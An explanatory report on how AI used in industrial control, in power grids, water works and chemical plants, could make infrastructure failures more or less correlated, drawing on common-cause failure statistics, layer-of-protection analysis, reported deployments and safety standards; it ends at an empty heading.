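# AI in industrial control and the risk of correlated infrastructure failures

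## What makes failures in industrial control systems correlated?

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that runs the physical process in, for example, a power station, water works, refinery or assembly line. Engineers call the wider field operational technology. Operators have used statistical methods in this field for many years and are now adding artificial intelligence, mostly machine-learning models that learn patterns from a plant's own data. One worry is that AI could make failures correlated, meaning that several units or sites fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. AI could also make failures less correlated by catching faults early or stopping them from spreading.

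Engineers worried about correlated failures long before AI. A standard defence against breakdown is redundancy, installing two or more units where one would do, but it works only as far as the units fail independently. The nuclear industry took up the problem first. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

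### The parts of a control system

A water works might filter river water, dose it with chlorine and pump it up to a tank. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine. A controller, usually a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the measurement with a set point, the value the operators want, and calculates a correction. An actuator, here the dosing valve, carries out the correction. The sensor then measures the result and the loop repeats, with each cycle taking anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a typical installation as many such loops, some nested so that the measurement in one loop fixes the set point of another. In the water works, the tank level might fix the pumping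 rate, and the pumping rate the chlorine dose. A faulty level sensor in the tank can then upset the dosing even though the dosing equipment works properly.

Supervisory systems sit above the local controllers. Within one site, this is often a distributed control system, which sends set points to the controllers and gathers their data. For equipment scattered across a county, the operator uses a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, in which a control centre polls each remote pumping station, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send it new set points. Control room staff watch the screens, change set points and, if they must, run the process by hand. Stouffer and colleagues point out that dividing a process among local controllers limits the effect of any one fault. The supervisory layer partly undoes that protection, since a wrong command from the centre can reach every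 station.

A safety instrumented system is an automatic system whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. These systems are most common in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants, but they are also useful at a site that stores chlorine gas. There, gas detectors in the cylinder room feed a logic unit, which closes a shutoff valve if the concentration passes a threshold, regardless of the dosing controller's commands. Engineers keep the safety system separate from the ordinary controls because a fault in those controls may start the accident it guards against. If both systems relied on the same sensor or computer, one fault could cause the leak and also disable the response to it. Traditional designs had no connection between the two, but some newer ones link them, and a single vendor may supply both in one device. The link gives the control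 system access to the safety system's data, but it also means that one fault could affect both.

Engineers commonly sort all this equipment with the Purdue model, a hierarchy of levels from 0 to 5. Joint guidance on AI in operational technology from the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, describes what belongs on each level. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, and level 1 the local controllers. Level 2 handles local supervision through the SCADA or distributed control system and the operator screens. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. A program's level roughly indicates how directly it can move a valve and how many valves it can affect.

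### Common cause, cascade and synchronised response

In a common-cause failure, several units fail because of one shared defect, input or event. For example, a technician might miscalibrate every level sensor on a tank, so that they all read low together. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, divides the explanation for such failures into a root cause and a coupling factor. Here the root cause is the calibration error, and the coupling factor is whatever exposes all the sensors to it, such as the same technician, the same procedure, or similar instruments on the same vessel. A coupling factor doesn't trigger a failure by itself, but it lets one root cause affect many units. An engineer can address the root cause by training the technician, or the coupling factor by fitting sensors that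 work on different principles.

Control equipment has strong coupling factors. Stouffer and colleagues report that it often stays in service for 10 to 15 years and that support usually comes through a single vendor. A shared defect can therefore remain in many plants for a long time. Software couples units more tightly still, because identical copies contain identical defects. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents running the same model tended strongly to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities did not give the reliability of the group. Those agents were software assistants and controlled no plant, but the same calculation would also be invalid for any two controllers that share a model.

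In a cascading failure, one failure overloads or disables other units, which then fail in turn, even if they share no defect. For example, a power cut stops the pumps, the hilltop tank drains, and the hospital below loses its water. Stouffer and colleagues describe a longer chain that starts inside a control system. A grid operator loses the microwave link that carries its SCADA data. The loss of monitoring and control takes a large generating unit offline and cuts power to a transmission substation. The resulting imbalance spreads across the grid, and the blackout reaches refineries, pipelines and water treatment. Each step takes some time, so operators have a chance to intervene. They may not have that chance in a common-cause failure, since miscalibrated sensors, for example, are all wrong from the start. The shorter the steps, the less time operators have. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of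 this problem with unreliable AI, whose possible effects they say include a greater risk of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions".

The remaining route is a synchronised response, in which many working units take the same action at once and the combined effect does the harm. For example, several hundred water works could start their pumps in the minute when electricity turns cheap, and the surge could overload the regional grid. Every controller would have done what its owner wanted, so a test of any one of them would find no fault, and no failure would be logged until the grid tripped. This can happen even if the units are not copies of each other, as long as they monitor the same signal and react to it in much the same way.

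A real event can combine a common cause with a cascade. Winter Storm Uri struck Texas in February 2021. According to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*, the failures began in natural gas production and spread to gas-fired power stations, the wider Texas grid, water distribution and the petrochemical industry, and people died. Weather that disables many gas wells within the same few days is a common cause, and the failures that follow downstream are a cascade.

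### The common-cause fraction

Engineers can quantify common-cause failure. The cylinder line in the chlorine store could have two shutoff valves in series, so that either can stop the gas. Each valve has a probability p of failing to close when the safety system triggers it. If the valves were independent, the probability that both fail would be p².

The common-cause fraction, which engineers write as the Greek letter beta (β), is the share of a unit's failures that also take out its counterpart. It divides p into a part that strikes one valve alone, (1 − β)p, and a part that strikes both, βp. Both valves fail if each suffers its own separate failure, or if the shared cause occurs:

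P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

If each of two valves fails with probability p = 0.01, and a shared cause accounts for β = 5 percent of those failures, the probability that both fail is about 0.00059. Separate failures contribute 0.0095 squared, or about 0.00009, and the shared cause contributes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The total is almost six times the 0.0001 expected if the valves failed independently.

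Under this formula, neither more reliable valves nor more valves of the same type remove the problem. With p = 0.001, the probability of a double failure falls to about 0.00005, but that is now about fifty times the figure for independent valves. If the shared cause disables every valve, as the simple model assumes, a third valve lowers the probability of total failure only from 0.00059 to about 0.00050.

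Published values of β come from checklists and failure records. The best-known checklist is in IEC 61508-6, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on functional safety. The checklist covers hardware-related common-cause failures (IEC, 2010). An engineer answers about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training, and the score gives a β between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic units, or between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. A checklist that Humphreys published in 1987 allowed values from 0.01 to 30 percent.

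Field records from oil and gas suggest that the standard's range can be too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations and classified the failures with the people who ran the equipment. They suggested β values from 11 percent for pressure safety valves to 20 percent for fire dampers, where an earlier handbook had used 5 to 7 percent. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions for redundant safety equipment may have been too optimistic. These estimates are uncertain, however. Among 346 level sensors, the team found 54 dangerous failures that no self-test had caught, 13 of them in three shared events, and three reasonable formulas gave a β of 13, 18 or 24 percent from the same records. The study also counted simultaneous failures of components that did not back each other up, which can raise the estimate.

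Nuclear records give lower figures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), written at Idaho National Laboratory for the US nuclear regulator, puts the generic value for a pair of components at about 2 percent, down from an earlier estimate of 4 percent. Pooled data for 2006 to 2020 gave 1.3 percent for failures on demand, such as a pump that will not start, and 2.2 percent for failures in operation. Some types of equipment were below 1 percent, but travelling screens, the moving filters at a plant's water intake, reached 15 percent when extreme conditions such as a surge of debris plugged them. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts failures by cause, likewise found higher values for environmental causes, with starting estimates two to three times the generic ones.

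| β | Equipment | Chance that both units fail, if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent units | 0.00010 |
| 2% | Generic nuclear pair (Ma and Kvarfordt) | 0.00030 |
| 5% | Worked example above | 0.00059 |
| 12% | Oil and gas shutdown valves (Hauge and colleagues) | 0.00128 |
| 20% | Oil and gas fire dampers (Hauge and colleagues) | 0.00206 |

The nuclear data also suggest that the simple model is too pessimistic about larger groups. In groups of four units that back each other up, about 0.25 percent of failures disable all four, and in groups of eight, about 0.02 percent disable all eight. A shared cause more often disables some of the units than all of them.

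It is doubtful how far this evidence applies to AI, because the figures describe hardware, mostly inside a single plant. The US database records shared failures one reactor at a time, and Ma and colleagues report that analysts worry about using its values across neighbouring reactors, where they expect the coupling to be weaker in most cases. That expectation is reasonable for pumps, which have less in common when they sit in different buildings, but copies of one program are identical at any distance. Ma and colleagues treat digital controls as a separate problem, because one digital fault can disable several systems with different functions, and they want analysts to model such links explicitly instead of including them in a fraction. Shared failures at US reactors also fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which is good for safety but leaves less data for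 estimates.

### Disruption, catastrophe and the average

A disruptive failure stops production or interrupts a service. A catastrophic failure causes deaths, a major release or destruction, or the region-wide loss of an essential service. A false alarm that closes a plant's chlorine valves and shuts the plant down for an afternoon is a disruption, and the safety system has behaved as its designers intended. Reliability engineers make a related distinction between component failures. Hauge and colleagues define a dangerous failure as one that can leave a component in a hazardous state or unable to do its job. A safe failure cannot, although it may well halt production. A valve seizing open is a dangerous failure even if nobody notices for months, but it becomes part of a catastrophe only if gas escapes while the valve is stuck and the other safeguards also fail.

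A shutdown is usually a good outcome for a single plant, but it may not be for a network. A power station that trips to protect its turbine is safe, but if enough stations trip within a few minutes, the region loses power. Failures that are safe at each site can therefore be catastrophic when they are correlated.

The average number of failures and the chance of many at once can move in opposite directions, so it matters which one is measured. Suppose 100 water plants are each out of service on 1 percent of days, independently of one another. On an average day one is down, and the chance that ten or more are down is about 1 in 13 million. Then all of them install the same control program, which halves the everyday faults but has a hidden defect that stops all 100 plants together on one day in 10,000. The average falls to about half a plant a day, a gain every operator would see in the logs.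 But the chance of losing all of them on a given day rises from almost zero to 1 in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. There is a roughly 70 percent chance that ten years of records would contain no such day.

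## Where is AI used in industrial control, and what is it allowed to do?

A program shared by 100 water plants can stop them all on the same day only if it has the authority to stop them. If it only forecast the next day's demand, a defect would give all 100 plants a wrong forecast, but the staff at each plant would still decide what to do. AI in industrial control can have five levels of authority, each with a different safeguard between the AI's output and the machinery.

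| What the AI does | Example in a water works | What happens before equipment moves |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts or advises | Predicts demand, or recommends a lower chlorine dose | An operator reads the advice and decides whether to act |
| Sets targets | Sends the dosing controller a new set point | The ordinary controller works towards the target |
| Operates equipment | Chooses how far to open the dosing valve | The control system checks the command against fixed limits |
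| Writes control code | Drafts the program that runs the dosing loop | An engineer reviews, tests and installs the program |
| Takes part in protection | Judges whether a gas reading is dangerous | Possibly nothing, because protection acts automatically |

### Forecasts and advice

Grid operators have to match generation to demand at every moment, so they have long relied on forecasts. ERCOT manages about 90 percent of Texas's electrical load, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the tools it was using in August 2025. One machine-learning tool forecasts how much charge the state's grid batteries will hold. Another forecasts the demand of large flexible loads, customers who can change their consumption quickly. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour. They average the results of seven kinds of model, and a neural network supplies an extra forecast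 for some extreme weather. Averaging cancels errors that differ from model to model, but not an error that all the models share, such as one caused by a bad measurement in their common data.

ERCOT staff use these forecasts to analyse the market, and neither tool operates a breaker. Advice can still affect machinery indirectly if an automatic program takes it as an input. ERCOT found that wrong input data to its dispatch software, which calculates how much each power station should generate, caused most of its pricing anomalies, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. It is developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner.

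PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has tried many uses of AI and dropped several, for reasons described in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024). A model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids did well in tests, but PJM had no staff to maintain it. Another project flagged unusual electricity use as a storm crossed the region, but the flags gave operators no guidance on what to do. A 2022 windstorm that caused 16 transmission outages prompted PJM to test a method for choosing which lines to disconnect in an emergency. The tests succeeded, but staff concluded that an operator would still have to check each plan before PJM sent it out.

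Forecasting models also lose accuracy when conditions move away from those in their training data, a problem called model drift. Walter and colleagues give the example of the Covid-19 restrictions, which cut PJM's weekday peak load by an average of 10.4 percent between March and May 2020. The restrictions changed habits in many regions within weeks of each other, so forecasts at separate utilities could go wrong together even if each utility had built its own model.

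Other grid operators report similar uses. The international engineering association CIGRE surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* identifies five mature or promising uses: forecasting renewable generation, testing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing overloaded lines. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found that US utilities were using AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and the difficulty of auditing AI were holding back wider use.

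Refineries use AI for advice too. At Chevron's El Segundo refinery in California, an AI tool recommends actions on the operator's console when a critical alarm goes off, according to the trade site ManufacturingTomorrow.

### Targets for ordinary controllers

Software set targets in process plants long before machine learning arrived. Simple loops, such as one that doses chlorine, usually use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. Many plants add advanced process control, a program that uses a mathematical model of the process to update the loops' targets, called set points. AI can replace that program, or an operator who types in the set points. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese automation company, lists AI that changes set points as one of its products, between AI that only suggests them and AI that operates valves.

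AI is also used outside the process industries. In August 2018 Google announced that an AI system was running the cooling in several of its data centres. The system sent its instructions to each site's local control system, which checked them before carrying them out.

With this arrangement, the ordinary controller still handles sudden disturbances, and engineers can limit the range of targets it accepts. But the controller cannot detect a poor target within that range, and will work towards it as it would a good one.

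### The ENEOS Materials distillation column

The best-documented case of AI operating valves is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR Corporation owned the plant when the project started, and ENEOS Materials took it over in April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature.

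Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a plant where operators had to keep the liquid in a column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, since any shortfall in heat meant burning fuel to make steam. These aims conflict, and rain or a change in air temperature can upset both. PID and advanced process control had not achieved both aims, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

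Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, and over many trials it learns which actions earn the most. Trial and error on a working chemical plant would be dangerous, so the project, which began in August 2020, went through four stages:

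1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and the algorithm learned to control the simulated column.
2. They checked the resulting controller against past and live plant data. They looked at whether it was stable, what it did when problems occurred, and whether experienced operators agreed with its choices. If they could not explain its behaviour, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the AI only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system.
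4. The AI then set the valves itself.

In the first full trial, the AI ran the column without a break for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never took over, and all the product met its specification. However, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

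After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system, and described it as the first reinforcement learning AI that any company had adopted to control a plant directly. The companies reported that steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions were 40 percent lower than under manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the column's liquid level.

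Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said at a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the valve settings the AI could choose. The plant's existing alarms stayed on, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. A separate safety system could still act, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could switch the AI off at any time and go back to ordinary control.

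Sakura reported that the AI had been in routine production for more than four years, with no problems caused by the model. It holds the liquid level within about 5 percent of its target, and plant staff have said they would like to reach 2 percent.

All these figures come from the companies, which have an interest in the project's success, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The companies' accounts also seem to conflict. The 2023 announcement cites as a strength that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first trial. The two passages may refer to different shutdowns, but whether the same model stayed in use matters for judging how well such a controller handles model drift.

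The safety record is encouraging but short. If model failures occur at a constant rate, four years without one is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. The record also covers only one column, so it can't be used to judge whether several such controllers would fail together.

### Larger processes

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at a much larger site. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The process washes the gas with an amine solution that absorbs the acid gases, then uses steam to recover the solution. Engineers again trained the AI on a simulator and handed over control in three phases, keeping the plant's existing safety functions. Early results showed 10 to 15 percent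 less amine and steam use and about 5 percent less electricity use, though Yokogawa was still evaluating the system in detail.

Fadhili and Yokkaichi share an algorithm, a supplier and a brand of control system, CENTUM VP. They don't share a trained model, since each controller learned on a simulator of its own plant. A flaw in the algorithm or its connection to the control system could therefore affect both plants, while a flaw that one controller learned from its simulator would probably affect only that plant.

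The US company Honeywell has tested AI that handles abnormal situations as well as routine adjustments at a petrochemical site that Borouge runs in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell powers industry first AI autonomous energy facility*, a January 2026 press release, describes a proof of concept in a live production environment that could raise efficiency by up to 20 percent. ManufacturingTomorrow reports that the system could run a furnace and a gas redistillation unit through specific failure scenarios without human intervention. Honeywell then turned the technology into a product, Experion Cognition, which recommends actions and makes some decisions automatically. ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais* reports that commercial sales are planned for the third quarter of 2026 and that the assistant predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes in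 advance on average.

These results are weaker evidence than those from Yokkaichi because a proof of concept can show only that the AI handles failures its designers chose, and other failures are usually harder to handle.

### Control code and protection

AI that writes control code can have a longer-lasting effect than an AI controller, even if it never sends a command to a valve. A mistake in that code takes effect on every control cycle until someone finds it, and engineers can spread the mistake to many machines by reusing the code.

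Siemens and Microsoft announced an assistant of this kind in October 2023 that generates and debugs code for industrial controllers. The German bearing and car-parts maker Schaeffler was an early user. The main safeguard is that an engineer reviews and tests the code before loading it onto a controller. That review happens once, whereas an operator watching an AI controller can step in at any time.

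Emerson, a US automation company, gives AI a smaller role in control logic (Emerson, 2026). Its Sequence Assistant, announced in July 2026 for power and water plants, identifies why an automatic sequence has stalled, for example during the start-up of a steam turbine, and recommends a correction to the operator.

Protection is the level with the least evidence of AI in use. The joint government guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the uses of small pre-trained models on some modern local controllers, but it names no plant or product that uses them this way. At Yokkaichi and Fadhili, AI controls the process while conventional systems still handle safety. AI that decides when to cut power to customers in a grid emergency would also count as protection, but most work on it is still research.

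### Language models in the control room

Industrial companies first used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly for office work. The joint guidance places them mostly on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant, while older kinds of predictive model are more common closer to the equipment. In PJM's first trial, a group of staff used a chatbot for several months to search the company's public manuals and market rules. PJM judged it imperfect but potentially a large help to productivity. ISON's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024) reports that grid operators in an international network were considering similar tools, including assistants that answer questions about desk procedures.

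ERCOT's 2025 review proposes that language models could interpret live grid data and recommend emergency measures, such as cutting power to some customers. It also warns that the models are unreliable for critical uses because they are probabilistic and not grounded in physical principles.

Researchers have built prototypes for the control room. Ben Kroposki of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, described two in a December 2025 presentation. One, eGridGPT, combines a language model with a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the real grid) so that operators can test a recommendation before using it. The other, an alarm assistant, proposes steps such as restarting a communication link or changing the output of power stations, and prompts the operator to answer yes or no to each one.

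Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, which would leave an operator 3.6 seconds for each. An AI assistant could be very useful during such a flood, but operators too busy to read the alarms may also be too busy to check the assistant's reasoning, and could end up approving its recommendations as a formality.

Security rules slow adoption in the United States. Kroposki said that the reliability standards for the North American grid currently allow no cloud service, so his team wants its model to run on the operator's own computers, even on a laptop. ERCOT's review notes only that the definitions in those standards may need revision before grid operators can use cloud computing for protected systems. These rules also affect the risk of correlated failures, because a model that runs separately at each control centre doesn't stop everywhere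 when one cloud provider has an outage, although identical copies would still share their defects.

By the second half of 2026, AI agents were on sale for control rooms. In July, Emerson announced five agents that run continuously alongside its control system for power and water plants. They sort alarms, diagnose faults and predict equipment failures, and are designed to leave every command to the operator. The same month, the US Department of Energy announced 278 research projects under its Genesis Mission, several of them on grid operation. One will develop AI agents for the local networks that deliver electricity to customers, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

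Engineers who plan the grid also use AI agents. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses them to prepare studies of whether a new power station can safely connect. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. Conventional simulation software still runs the physics calculations, and engineers make the final decisions. An error they miss could remain in the grid's design for years, but they have far more time to catch mistakes than an operator has in an emergency.

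### How many sites let AI act without approval?

No published survey seems to count the sites where AI acts on a physical process without human approval. The evidence consists of individual deployments, statements from people in the industry, and surveys of slightly different questions.

Robert Lee, the chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, writes in the company's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that companies are starting to move AI from supporting roles into the control loop. He describes serious discussions, and some early deployments, of AI agents that make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He thinks boards and investors are pushing companies to adopt AI faster than they can test it. He also asks what would happen if an AI supplier collapsed and its systems disappeared overnight, which could leave many customers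 without them at once.

Lee doesn't name any sites or give any numbers. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial systems, and his article recommends the company's product, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risk. The deployments at Fadhili and Ruwais support his view of the direction of change but provide little evidence of its scale.

The nearest survey figures are for cyber security. Takepoint Research asked industrial organisations about AI that can act without step-by-step human instruction, and found that 5.0 percent had it in production and another 16.2 percent were running a pilot or proof of concept. Nozomi Networks, which sponsored the survey with another security supplier, published the results in July 2026 in *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment*. The questionnaire, which Industrial Cyber hosted, limited the question to security functions such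 as detecting intruders, so the figures could overstate or understate how many organisations use AI to control physical processes such as distillation.

Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026) found that 62 percent of manufacturers were focusing their AI on operations, 48 percent were still only piloting AI, and 7 percent had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident. "Operations" can include scheduling and purchasing as well as machine control, so the 62 percent figure doesn't show how often AI controls equipment.

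Many companies may not know what AI is allowed to do at their own sites. Nozomi Networks reported that only 11.9 percent of respondents to the Takepoint survey had formally reviewed which of their AI's decisions could alter the physical process, interfere with safety systems or interrupt operations. Some of the others may have had no such AI to review, but the rest could not say with confidence how much authority their AI already has.

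## Why might AI leave the probability of a catastrophic accident unchanged?

An AI program that controls a valve can upset a process, but several protection layers can still stop the upset from becoming an accident. The upset, which engineers call the initiating event, might be a valve that sticks or a controller that works towards a wrong set point. Each layer is an independent safeguard, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown or a relief valve, and an accident happens only if all of them fail. Where companies keep AI in the ordinary controls, as at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, it can change how often upsets begin but does not affect the layers that stop them. On this argument, the chance of a catastrophe depends mainly on the layers, which AI leaves unchanged.

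### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers quantify this reasoning with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Purdue University's training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* applies the method to an accident in which a distillation column bursts under pressure. AI controls the same type of equipment at Yokkaichi.

The analyst first decides how rare the accident must be. The course suggests a limit of once in 100,000 years for an accident that kills one person and once in a million years for one that kills several. Next, the analyst lists the initiating events and estimates how often each occurs. In the column, a control loop regulates the pressure by moving a valve on the vapour line at the top. If the loop fails and closes the valve, pressure builds up. The course assumes that an ordinary control loop fails once in ten years.

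The analyst then gives each protection layer a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when the plant needs it. The column could have three layers:

- An alarm sounds and an operator cuts the heat. The standard figure for failure is 0.1.
- A safety instrumented system reads three pressure sensors of its own. If two of them show dangerous pressure, it shuts two valves on the fuel supply to the heater, and either valve is enough. A system of this grade, safety integrity level (SIL) 2 on a scale of 1 to 4, counts as 0.01.
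- A spring-loaded relief valve opens and lets vapour out. It also counts as 0.01.

The last step is to multiply:

0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year

The column is expected to burst about once in a million years, which just meets the limit for an accident with several deaths. The table shows how AI could change the result.

| Case | Upsets a year | Alarm and operator | Safety system | Relief valve | One accident in |
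|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 years |
| AI halves the upsets | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2,000,000 years |
| AI doubles the upsets | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 500,000 years |
| AI causes the upset and supplies the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100,000 years |
| AI also runs the safety system | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 years |

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates risk in powers of ten, and it counts a safeguard as a layer only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold. If AI halved or doubled the number of upsets, the change would be smaller than the rounding in the figures, so it is fair to call the probability of a catastrophic accident unchanged in either case.

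Losing a layer of protection matters much more. Purdue University tells analysts not to count equipment in a control loop as protection if that loop's failure started the accident. Suppose an AI misreads the pressure as normal and closes the vapour valve. If the same AI decides when to sound the alarm, the alarm also stays silent, and the accident rate rises tenfold. An AI that halved the upsets but took over the alarm would make the column five times as likely to burst. It would have to prevent 90 percent of upsets to make up for the lost alarm.

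### Why AI might even lower the risk

Upsets are far more common than accidents, so staff would notice a bad AI controller long before it caused a disaster. If AI raised the upsets in the example from one every ten years to one a year, the accident rate would rise only to one in 100,000 years. The control room would get a serious alarm every year, and about one in ten of those upsets would shut down the column, so the company would lose production. The company would then have evidence of the problem and a financial reason to fix the AI or switch it off.

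AI could also remove human mistakes. Purdue University assumes that people make a mistake about 0.1 times a year on a monthly task and about once a year on a daily task. If an operator's mistake causes an upset, a strict analyst would give no credit for the same operator's response to the alarm, because it is not an independent safeguard. Daily manual control would then cause an accident once in 10,000 years, even with the safety system and relief valve in place.

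A controller that failed as rarely as an ordinary loop would cut that rate a hundredfold, provided it left the operator with a separate alarm. Nobody has shown that an AI controller is this reliable. The AI at Yokkaichi went four years without a model failure, which is compatible with as many as 0.75 failures a year. But even 0.75 failures a year would mean only one accident in about 130,000 years. The AI also removed many chances for error, because operators there had been adjusting the valves about 35,000 times a year.

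Data from other plants support the idea that people cause many upsets. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined studies that British fuel companies submitted after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot. In all the studies assessed, human factors dominated a number of the estimated upset rates. But AI that runs a process can remove only some of these errors, because it doesn't stop a technician from wiring a sensor wrongly or leaving a valve shut after maintenance.

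### What safety standards allow

The argument that AI won't increase the probability of a catastrophic accident also assumes that companies will keep AI out of the safety system. Functional-safety standards, which govern automatic protection, partly support that assumption.

The main standard is IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition is still in force. Its software part lists AI as a possible way to correct faults but does not recommend it for SIL 2 or above. A third edition is nearly finished. Voting on its general part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the revised scope covers AI.

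The new edition builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its authors note that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. They sort AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer has chosen and checked.
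- Class II is AI that meets those standards only in part, but for which extra tests and methods can fill the gap.
- Class III is AI for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

Deep-learning models usually fall into class II or III. The draft of the new IEC 61508 that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment applies to class I. It applies to class II only together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, and it does not list class III. ISO/IEC was still collecting comments on the third part of TS 22440, which gives examples, until April 2026. A company that wants to put a neural network in a safety system therefore has incomplete rules to follow, and an assessor would have good reason to reject the system.

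CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) rejects autonomous control by generative AI wherever a failure would have severe consequences, and states that a person must make the final decision. This briefing came from a working group of the International Society of Automation that included staff from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. It also describes an older solution for digital equipment that is too complex to verify fully. Engineers surround the equipment with a simple protective device that they can test completely and that keeps the equipment within safe bounds.

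The suppliers' briefing is less strict about other kinds of machine learning, which it accepts if they are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. This is weak protection, because a deterministic model can be wrong every time a situation missing from its training data arises. Both documents are also only advice. The briefing notes that suppliers sell to all 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, while only a few of those sectors have a regulator that could make such advice mandatory.

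### Slow adoption in safety-critical work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations change much more slowly than technology does. They think adoption will be slowest where errors are dangerous, and that people will keep control of AI with familiar engineering methods, such as fail-safes, circuit breakers and strict limits on what a program may access. If they are right, engineers will have time to find the weaknesses of AI controllers while only a few plants depend on them.

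Industrial control has mostly followed this pattern so far. ENEOS Materials took more than two and a half years to formally adopt AI on one column, and operators still issue every command when using Emerson's control-room agents.

Safety-critical fields are not always cautious before they adopt AI, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but hospitals were already using it when outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Dragos's chief executive has described a similar problem in industry, where boards and investors want AI sooner than staff can test it.

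Slow adoption only delays any change in risk. It limits how many plants are exposed to AI in a given year but doesn't strengthen any one plant's protection layers. If those layers stay independent of the AI, the argument for an unchanged probability holds even if adoption is fast.

### When the argument fails

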